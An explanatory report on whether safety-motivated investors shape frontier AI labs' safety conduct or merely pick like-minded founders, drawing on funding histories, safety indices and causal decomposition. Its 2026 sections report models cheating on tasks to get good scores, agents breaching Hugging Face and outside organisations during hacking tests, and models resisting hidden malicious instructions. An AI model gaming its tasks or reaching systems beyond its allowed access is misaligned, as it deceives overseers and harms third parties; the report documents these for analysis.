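# Do investors shape how safely AI labs behave, or choose labs that already behave that way?

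## The question, and why a correlation cannot answer it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is more precise. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts the model's developer as large if the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

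Training on that scale costs more than a young company earns, so a lab without a rich parent company depends on investors for years. Some of these investors say that reducing the risks of AI is a main reason they invest, and this report calls them safety-motivated. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) recounts that Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from Skype, backed both DeepMind and Anthropic early for this reason. People often contrast labs backed by safety-motivated investors with labs funded by growth-focused investors, who mainly want a financial return.

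Suppose labs with safety-motivated backers behave more carefully than other labs. The backers may have changed what those labs did, or they may have picked founders whose labs would have been about as careful whoever funded them.

### What an investor gets for the money

A private lab raises money in funding rounds, which are named by letter. In each round, it agrees with investors on a price for the whole company and sells them new shares at that price. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. Anthropic (2026) reported raising $65 billion in its Series H in May 2026, at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion. Post-money means that the valuation includes the new cash, so the buyers in that round got about 6.7 percent of the company. Between rounds the lab spends what it has raised, and it must satisfy investors again before the money runs out. This arrangement, called staged financing,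 gives investors some influence over a lab even when they have no formal power over it.

Some labs eventually sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, in an initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That month OpenAI was still raising money privately, in a round of $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026).

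A share is part ownership of a company, and ordinarily entitles its holder to part of the profits and part of the price if someone buys the company. A vote lets its holder help decide shareholder matters, most importantly who sits on the board. A board seat makes its holder a director, and the directors appoint the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. One director among several can ask for documents and argue for a delay, but can still be outvoted. Lawyers and economists use the term "control rights" for votes, board seats and vetoes, to distinguish them from the claim on profits.

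In a simple company, investors who provide money also get control rights, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a share structure that largely separates them. Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, carry one vote each. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the co-founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Class T shares also carry no claim on profits, but they let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports five classes of common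 stock in all, including one for employees that carries only limited votes.

The amount an investor pays for shares is a poor guide to its formal power. When Anthropic went public, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26 billion for Class N shares, which carry no general vote. The public buyers hold Class A shares, which do. But according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all Class A holders together have only 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote the same way.

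Investors can also have influence without formal power. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, the finance scholars Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend mention that venture capitalists (investors in young private companies) advise and shape senior management and help companies get key resources after investing, none of which requires a vote. Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board himself, and argued instead for a researcher he trusted to share his worries.

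### Safety conduct, and what a lab says about itself

Safety conduct is what a lab observably does about risk. An outsider can often find out whether a lab tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release, whether it let independent experts test it, and whether it delayed or restricted the release afterwards. The outsider can also compare the lab's published commitments with its later behaviour, look up the safety research it pays for, and see how it responds to incidents.

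The fullest public attempt to record all this is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Some of the indicators cover what companies actually do. The section on risk assessment, for instance, is meant to cover "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", and includes controlled trials of how far a model helps people to do harm. But other indicators give companies credit for what they say, such as signing a voluntary code or endorsing a public statement.

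Mixing statements with conduct is risky, because what companies say doesn't always match what they do. The same reviewers found a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between the leaders' reassuring messages and the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. A promise to pause development if a model proves too dangerous is a statement, whereas keeping that promise when a competitor is ahead, or quietly rewriting it, would be conduct. According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges by mid-2026. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) covered this retreat.

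Even the record of conduct has large gaps. The Institute relies mainly on public information, assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, and acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish labs that do little from labs that disclose little. It cannot see how much a lab spends on protecting its models from theft, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Tallinn also co-founded the Institute, which is relevant when using its grades to judge the labs he backed, although an outside panel assigns the grades, not the Institute's staff.

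Independent testing of the models fills part of the gap. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates do not depend on what a lab chooses to disclose, but they measure its conduct only indirectly, because they depend on its technical skill and on which of its models the testers picked.

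California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, so some of their statements carry legal risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but the public will see those reports only in anonymised and aggregated form.

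### Selection and influence

Selection is the part of the difference in how safely labs behave that was there before the investor arrived, because investors and founders with similar views chose each other. Suppose two founders pitch to the same investor, who worries about AI safety. The first founder has already decided to hold back every model until outsiders have tested it, and the second thinks this is a waste of time. The investor funds the first. A year later, the first founder's lab tests more than the second's, but it would have done so with any other investor.

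Influence is the change in a lab's conduct caused by having one investor rather than another. For example, a founder might plan to release a model in June, but an investor on his board persuades the other directors to wait until September for the results of outside tests. If a growth-focused investor had held that seat, the lab would have released the model in June.

An investor who hopes to do good needs to know whether investors influence how labs behave or select labs that already behave well. Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy had been "to displace money that doesn’t care". If selection explains all of the difference in safety between labs, displacing that money did not change how the labs behaved, though it might still have affected whether a careful lab could exist or grow. By 2023 Tallinn thought that his plan had failed. His judgment is some evidence, but he too had seen only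 what happened with his money in the companies, not what would have happened without it.

If investors influence how safely labs behave, a founder who wants to stay cautious has a reason to accept a lower valuation from a backer who will support caution later. If investors only choose labs that already behave as they like, she can take the best offer without expecting that choice to change how her lab behaves.

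Whether investors shape a lab's conduct affects whom a regulator should regulate. Senate Bill 53 places its duties on developers, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes transparency as the bill's way of holding them to account. That approach makes good sense if conduct comes from inside the lab, but if investors can shift it substantially, there is more of a case for also looking at who holds votes and board seats. The same question arises for venture capital. Many governments have tried to foster it in the hope of more innovation, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that such efforts would be misguided if venture capitalists simply pick companies that were going to succeed anyway.

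### Splitting the gap in two

The distinction has an exact form. Put safety conduct on a numerical scale and call it Y. Each lab has two possible values: Y1, its conduct with a safety-motivated investor, and Y0, its conduct with other investors only. Let D = 1 for the labs that have a safety-motivated investor and D = 0 for the rest, and let E[Y1|D=1] stand for the average of Y1 among the labs with D = 1, and so on. An observer who compares the two groups of labs sees

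E[Y1|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0].

Now subtract E[Y0|D=1], the conduct that the backed labs would have shown with other investors, and add it back again. The total stays the same but falls into two pieces:

E[Y1|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0] = (E[Y1|D=1] − E[Y0|D=1]) + (E[Y0|D=1] − E[Y0|D=0]).

The first bracket compares the backed labs with themselves under different investors, so it measures influence. The second compares the two groups as they would be if neither had a safety-motivated investor, so it measures selection.

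In an invented example, the backed labs score 7 for safety conduct and the others score 4, a gap of 3. If the backed labs would have scored 6 with other investors, influence accounts for 1 point of the gap (7 − 6) and selection for the other 2 (6 − 4).

The trouble is the 6. Nobody ever observes it, since a lab cannot both have an investor and not have the same investor. The 7 and the 4 are on the record, and they fit any of the following equally well (all figures again invented):

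| Backed labs' score with other investors | Influence | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | −1 | 4 |

The cases in the first and last rows are more plausible than they look. Selection would be negative if worried investors sought out careless labs to steer them, and the visible gap would then understate the investors' influence. Influence would be negative if, for example, a founder became less careful because a respected backer had given the lab a reputation for caution.

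The decomposition comes from *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, which explains it using hospitals. In an American survey, people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Everyone else averaged 2.07. It is more likely that ill people go to hospital than that hospitals make people ill, and this selection can be large enough to hide a real benefit from treatment. The survey covered nearly 98,000 people and the difference was far too big to be chance, but a larger sample would only make the estimate of that difference more precise, without separating the effect of treatment from selection.

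Research on AI labs has the same problem and no large sample. The labs differ in age, country, founders and parent company as well as in who backed them. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can observe, and Bernstein and colleagues, writing about venture capital, note that outsiders generally see only coarse information about private companies. Founders' private intentions are probably the difference that matters most here, and also the hardest to measure.

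Checking whether the investment or the safe behavior came first doesn't settle the question either. Venture-backed companies may grow faster after the investment because investors look for companies that are about to grow. Similarly, an investor might back a lab because they like the founder's plans for a safety team. The team would then appear a year after the investment, but not because of the investor's views. Economists can estimate investors' effect, mostly by finding events that change a company's investors, or their involvement, for unrelated reasons.

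### When both happen at once

Investors can both select labs and influence them, and the two can depend on each other. An investor who hopes to steer a lab has good reason to choose founders who are open to persuasion, and so selects the labs on which influence will work.

This affects how an estimate of influence can be used. In the invented example, influence on the backed labs was 1. Suppose the founders of the other labs take no advice, so a safety-motivated investor would have left those labs at 4. If each group makes up half the industry, the average effect of such an investor across all labs is 0.5. *Unconfoundedness*, a chapter of Scott Cunningham's textbook on causal inference, explains that a simple difference in averages can include a bias from unequal effects as well as selection bias. Here, the gap of 3 consists of the average effect of 0.5, selection bias of 2, and another 0.5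 because the backed labs respond more than average. An investor who found good evidence of influence at one lab, and therefore bought into another with stubborn founders, might have no influence there.

Founders also choose who sits on their boards. A founder who doubts she will stay cautious under competition might give a seat to a sceptic. If he later blocks a release that another director would have allowed, the formula counts the whole delay as influence, even though she chose him because she was already cautious.

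The formula also treats the other labs' conduct as fixed. Tallinn had mixed feelings about funding Anthropic because a new competitor might speed everybody up. Suppose he was right to worry, and the other labs in the invented example would have scored 5 if the backed labs had never existed. Then competition lowered their score to 4, and one point of the gap of 3 comes from the other labs getting worse.

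## Who backed which lab, and how the labs' safety records compare

The 3-point gap between backed labs and the rest was invented, but real labs do differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety-motivated backers early on, and they have the three best grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. Labs that started with venture capital or a parent company's profits have lower grades.

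The table covers seven labs. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023. Mistral, a French company founded the same year, lets users download and modify its models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in 2024. The safety grade is the Institute's overall grade, on the American scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The framework score comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risk on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

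| Lab | Main early funders | Their motive | Safety grade | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, FTX | Mostly reducing AI risk | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Donors, including Musk and Open Philanthropy | Mostly reducing AI risk | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Founders Fund, Musk, Tallinn; Google from 2014 | Mixed: return and AI risk | C (2.01) | 20% |
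| Meta | Its own advertising profits | Return | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | Musk, venture firms | Musk: a safer AI; firms: return | F (0.65) | 16% |
| Mistral | Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz | Return | F (0.33) | No framework |
| Safe Superintelligence | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global | Return | Not graded | Not graded |

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was also the main donor to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, put $500 million into Anthropic before collapsing. FTX's founder supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and counts AI among the most neglected risks.

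The investors' motives are less certain than their investments. Tallinn has explained his at length, and Musk said in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Venture firms seldom discuss their motives, so the claim that they invest for financial return is an inference from their business.

### How the two ratings work

The Institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence, which consists of company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey. The seven outside reviewers then grade each company against an absolute standard in whichever of the six domains they know, and decide for themselves how much each indicator within a domain matters. The Institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domains, and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. It appears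 to round down when it turns scores into letters, so OpenAI's 2.28 just misses a C+, although the Institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence of its text.

Tallinn has a conflict of interest because he co-founded the Institute and invested in Anthropic. The outside panel only reduces this conflict, since the Institute's staff still pick the reviewers and the evidence. But Musk gave the Institute $10 million in 2015, and his own lab still gets a failing grade. Shared beliefs may matter more than personal ties. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and another, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Founders who share these concerns will probably do more of what the reviewers reward, whoever funds them.

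The grade also rewards disclosure, more in some domains than in others. Information Sharing rewards almost nothing else, and one of its indicators gives companies credit for answering the Institute's survey. Safety Frameworks grades companies on their published plans. Risk Assessment and Current Harms come closest to measuring conduct, though they too favour companies that publish their test results. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company has run, and Current Harms mainly covers how its models perform and what harm they have done. The average of the letter grades in these two domains is 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.15 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta, 0.35 for xAI and 0 for Mistral. The companies rank in the same order as they do on the overall grade, except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie.

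A ranking based only on disclosure looks similar. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal. According to the trade site Aigazine, Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and Mistral 18. IBM, which is rarely mentioned in debates about catastrophic AI risk, came first with 95. The safety grades may therefore partly reflect that labs with safety-motivated backers publish more.

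Comparing backers with grades is partly circular in the Governance and Accountability domain. One of its four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Such a structure usually limits what investors can do, so the grade already includes some of the terms on which they invested. Anthropic's largest lead over OpenAI is in this domain, where it received a B and OpenAI a C.

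Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored only the written frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase like "we may consider", but companies get no credit for what they do in practice. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, after promising in its framework to share such results. This lapse did not affect xAI's score.

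On this measure, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework makes more explicit commitments. All the scores are low, and even a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would get 51 percent. The scored Anthropic policy dates from May 2025, and its February 2026 replacement weakened the company's promise to pause. The two ratings also overlap, since the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own Safety Frameworks domain.

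### What the models did in 2026

Tests of the models depend less on what companies publish, and they mostly support the top and bottom of the ranking. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models withstood its attacks, while those on xAI's and Google's did not. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tracker, the seven models that cheated least on tasks were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time. Google DeepMind is harder to rank because one of its models cheated even more often than xAI's, but two others were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

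The evidence for the index stops at June 3, 2026, and the Future of Life Institute still listed that edition as its latest in early December, so the grades don't reflect that summer's incidents. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Models from Meta and Google also reached outside systems during tests that year.

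Counting these incidents is a poor way to rank labs, and would put the four best-graded labs last. A lab can have this kind of accident only if its model is good at hacking and somebody tests it, and the public learns of it only if the lab or the victim reports it. xAI and Mistral may have been more careful, tested less, or noticed less, and the count doesn't show which.

The incidents make it harder to read a high rank as evidence that a lab is safe. Anthropic had the best grade, but some of its breaches dated back to April, months before it disclosed them. No company in the index scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. The reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

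The labs' responses are easier to compare, because pausing costs money. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, announced a broader pause for its most capable models in September, and shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. At least in public, OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic, although it also had the larger accident. By then both labs were raising most of their money from growth-focused investors.

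The two labs have also moved closer on outside scrutiny. Anthropic committed in September to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of this, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If they all comply, they will differ less on outside scrutiny, whoever funds them.

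The 2026 record therefore supports a rough division, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of xAI on most measures. Mistral is probably behind too, but there is less evidence from tests of its models. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much less certain, because it depends heavily on governance and disclosure, and the summer's events do not clearly favour either lab.

### Labs that do not fit the pattern

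Safe Superintelligence is named after its only stated goal. It raised its first $1 billion from ordinary venture firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has publicly dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. The firm also invested in xAI and Mistral, the two labs in the table with failing grades. So founders can raise money for a lab devoted to safety from people who do not share their worries. No one yet knows whether Safe Superintelligence will behave more safely than other labs. The index mainly covers companies that have deployed leading models, and it is not among the nine graded.

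Anthropic has kept its stated aims while its backers have changed. Safety-motivated investors supplied much of its early money, but Google and Amazon invested billions from 2023, and ordinary venture and growth funds led its later rounds. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the company still warned in its 2026 prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

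A company can easily restate its aims, so Anthropic's conduct matters more. Anthropic already ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, with the best score in every domain. In early 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. It lost the contract as a result, which makes the refusal stronger evidence than a statement. But Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause, and some former allies have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company described a struggle to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision.

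Competition seems a better explanation for this particular retreat than a change of investors at one lab. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from similar promises too, though their funding histories are quite different, and some of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors do. The weaker promise did come about three years after the large investments began, which is long enough for new growth investors to have made a difference.

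OpenAI took growth capital earlier. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, then set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The seven people who founded Anthropic left soon afterwards. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The timing fits the idea that growth-focused investors make a lab less careful. But the complaint was about OpenAI's leaders rather than its investors, and some of the former employees also said that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally.

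OpenAI's present grade fits less well with the idea that growth-focused investors quickly wipe out careful habits. Seven years after Microsoft's investment, OpenAI still ranks second, well above labs that never had donors. If the idea were right, its grade should be closer to xAI's by now. The original donors may have had a lasting effect through the nonprofit they funded, or they may have chosen founders who would have built much the same lab without them.

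Sorting labs by their investors' motives works least well for Musk. He funded DeepMind and OpenAI because he worried about AI, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, the lab he founded and funded himself. Either his stated motive was a poor guide to how he would run a lab, or other pressures outweighed it.

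### What six graded labs can show

Without Safe Superintelligence, six graded labs remain. If backers had nothing to do with grades, any order of the six would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to choose which three labs take the top three places, so the three with safety-motivated backers would take all of them by chance 1 time in 20, which is suggestive of a link between backers and grades.

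That figure depends on how one classifies xAI. If Musk counts as a safety-motivated backer, xAI joins the labs with such backers, and the group's four labs rank first, second, third and fifth. Only one of the 15 possible sets of four places is better, so luck would produce a result at least this good 2 times in 15, or about 13 percent of the time, which is much weaker evidence. Leaving xAI among the other labs and adding the three Chinese companies in the index lowers the figure to 1 in 84. But those companies work under different laws and disclosure habits, so including them makes the two groups less alike in other ways.

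The calculation also wrongly treats the labs as unrelated. Anthropic's founders and Sutskever came from OpenAI, and Musk helped start OpenAI before he started xAI. Tallinn and Musk each backed two of the top three labs. The six grades therefore contain less independent information than six grades for unrelated labs would.

Other differences between the labs match the grades about as closely as their backers do. The top three are older than xAI and Mistral, though Anthropic is only two years older. Their models are also among the most capable, which gives them more dangers to test for and more revenue to pay for the tests. Mistral releases its models for anyone to modify, which makes safeguards harder to maintain. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

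A lab's rank can also change faster than its investors do. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta still paid for its AI work from its own business, but the Institute's reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after it reshuffled its leadership. The reshuffle is therefore a more likely cause of Meta's rise than a change of funders.

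Even this small number of labs can still count against extreme claims. Safe Superintelligence makes it hard to argue that only safety-motivated investors will fund a lab whose declared purpose is safety, and xAI makes it hard to argue that having a backer who is worried about AI risk guarantees a careful lab.

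## The case that investors choose founders who already agree with them

On the selection view, Anthropic and DeepMind would have behaved much the same if ordinary venture firms had funded them from the start, because their founders already worried about AI. These founders and investors who shared their worry sought each other out. The best evidence for this view is the order of events, since an investor's money cannot have caused concerns that a founder voiced before it arrived.

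### Anthropic's founders before the first investment

In early 2016 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and Holden Karnofsky, the founder of a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. A Wall Street Journal article, which To Vima republished in 2026, describes a debate there with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders. Brockman thought AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. He considered quitting in 2017, when Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as people) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council.

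This account relies on interviews conducted years later with people who had taken sides by then. Published research is harder to reinterpret. Anthropic (2021) listed its team's earlier work when it announced its first funding round. The list includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as lead author, and GPT-3, the large language model whose development Amodei led at OpenAI. The founders had therefore shown both an interest in safety and a willingness to build more powerful systems before the investment, which is also a fair description of how Anthropic has behaved since.

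In late 2020, during his last weeks at OpenAI and months before Anthropic's Series A, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished two kinds of AI company. He described "market companies", including OpenAI, as trying to improve the world by selling useful products, and "public-good companies" as doing safety research and addressing the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

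Amodei has since said he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted the sincerity of its leaders, who made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*. Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026) reports that he gave a similar explanation in June 2026. But he and OpenAI's other leaders also fought over power and credit. He kept Brockman off the language-model project and was angry to be left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. These quarrels make his departure weaker evidence of his views on safety, but they don't suggest that an Anthropic investor gave him those views.

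Brockman and Amodei also disagreed about how to develop AI while they worked at the same lab with the same donors, so a difference in funders cannot explain their disagreement.

### How the founders and Tallinn chose each other

Tallinn met Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Semafor, Tallinn later offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but gave OpenAI no money in the end. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls him an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and draws on an interview with Tallinn.

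Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company. He went on to lead Anthropic's Series A, which the company announced on May 28, 2021. Moskovitz, Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Amodei said he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission".

This looks like an investor picking a founder he knew and agreed with, but the founders were also choosing their investors. Tallinn has since written that, as he understood it, they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He believes they could have raised as much money elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. If he is right, the founders may have accepted a lower valuation to get investors who shared their aims, and they must have had those aims already.

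Tallinn's account is one participant's testimony about what other people wanted. He was also answering critics who said he had helped speed up AI, and his defense is stronger if Anthropic would have found the money anyway. Still, his account fits the memo Amodei wrote before the round, when Amodei had no need to defend him.

Some people who worried about AI chose not to invest. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety. Tallinn says the same concern made him hesitate. The investors who remained therefore agreed with the founders about the danger and also accepted, despite any doubts, that building a new frontier lab was a reasonable response. An investor who agrees with a founder on both points will rarely need to change the founder's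 mind.

### DeepMind's founders and their mixed backers

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was writing about safety before the company existed. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post in which he criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for betting everything on one provably safe design. He suggested that it back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm would. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety, then concentrate on making a design safe once a team made serious progress.

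On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) summarised it two days later. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and some would get access to the largest supercomputers. He also expected that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system friendly to people. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind about a year later.

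The evidence about Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is later. In 2012 Musk told him that he wanted to go to Mars so that human consciousness could survive a disaster such as a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023). DeepMind had its first investors by then, so the conversation doesn't establish what Hassabis thought before any money came. But Musk had not yet invested, so Hassabis was warning a future investor about the danger.

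Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first large backer, had different worries. Thiel, the billionaire behind the venture firm Founders Fund, paid for the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the August 2010 summit because he wanted a minute with Thiel. According to Business Insider, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked, as planned, about why the bishop and the knight are equally valuable despite their different strengths, and got a meeting the next day. Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

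A year before they met, Thiel had said that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. The Singularity is the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours. So 70 percent of this first money came from someone who wanted AI sooner. Hassabis has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular, but the most likely reason is that Thiel believed AGI was possible. If so, a shared belief in the technology brought the founders and their first investor together, and caution played little part.

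Tallinn has corrected the claim that he funded DeepMind from the start. His investment fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, less than people often assume, though he also sat on the board.

Sources disagree about when Tallinn began to worry about AI. Kahn writes that investing in DeepMind first sparked Tallinn's concern. Semafor dates it to March 2009, when he talked for four hours with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The earliest of the three sources is Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a physics blog post reporting that Tallinn had told a conference he feared superhuman AI would wipe us out. DeepMind was already nine months old by then, so the post doesn't show whether his worry came before his investment. But under either account, Tallinn did not make Legg worry about AI. Tallinn either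 already shared the concern when he invested or picked it up through the company.

### Founders who took growth money

If growth-focused investors also select founders by their views on risk, the founders they back should have ignored or dismissed the dangers before raising money. Safe Superintelligence and xAI don't fit this pattern, since Sutskever and Musk had both publicly voiced concern about AI before they took venture money. Perhaps growth-focused investors care much more about a founder's talent than about his views on risk.

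xAI's failing grade is a further problem for the selection view, because Musk's early warnings would have led an observer to expect a careful lab. The view can survive this only if it concerns what founders are really prepared to do, which is much harder to document than what they say.

At OpenAI, Brockman's disagreements with Amodei date from 2016 and 2017, before Microsoft invested, which suggests that Microsoft did not create the more commercial side of OpenAI's thinking. But Brockman also became interested in effective altruism during those years, so he had some concern about the risks. Amodei's memo calling OpenAI a market company is less useful here because he wrote it more than a year after Microsoft invested, when the money could already have changed OpenAI.

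Mistral would be a better test, since it has ordinary venture backing and a failing grade. If its founders dismissed catastrophic risk before they took investors' money, selection could explain the low grade without any pressure from investors. Selection would explain much less if the founders had shared Legg's worries at that point. The test doesn't apply to Meta, which funds itself.

### How matching alone can produce a perfect correlation

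Economists use the term two-sided matching for a market in which investors and companies choose each other. In an invented example, three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each need one investor, and three investors, Vera, Max and Gil, will each fund one lab. The founders have already decided how their labs will behave, and no investor can change that. On a scale from 0 to 10, the labs' safety conduct is 8 for Alder, 5 for Birch and 2 for Cedar, and the investors' concern about AI risk is 9 for Vera, 5 for Max and 1 for Gil.

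Each side ranks the other:

| Who is choosing | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (conduct 8) | Vera | Max | Gil |
| Birch (conduct 5) | Vera | Max | Gil |
| Cedar (conduct 2) | Gil | Max | Vera |
| Vera (concern 9) | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Max (concern 5) | Birch | Alder | Cedar |
| Gil (concern 1) | Cedar | Birch | Alder |

Vera wants to invest in the most careful lab she can, and Gil wants to invest in the one that will release products fastest. Alder's founder shares Vera's concern. Birch's founder is less worried, but thinks that Vera's reputation would help Birch hire researchers.

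Each founder first approaches her favourite investor. The founders of Alder and Birch both go to Vera, and Cedar's founder goes to Gil. Vera prefers Alder, so she turns Birch down, while Gil accepts Cedar. Birch's founder then tries Max, her second choice, who agrees because Birch is his favourite.

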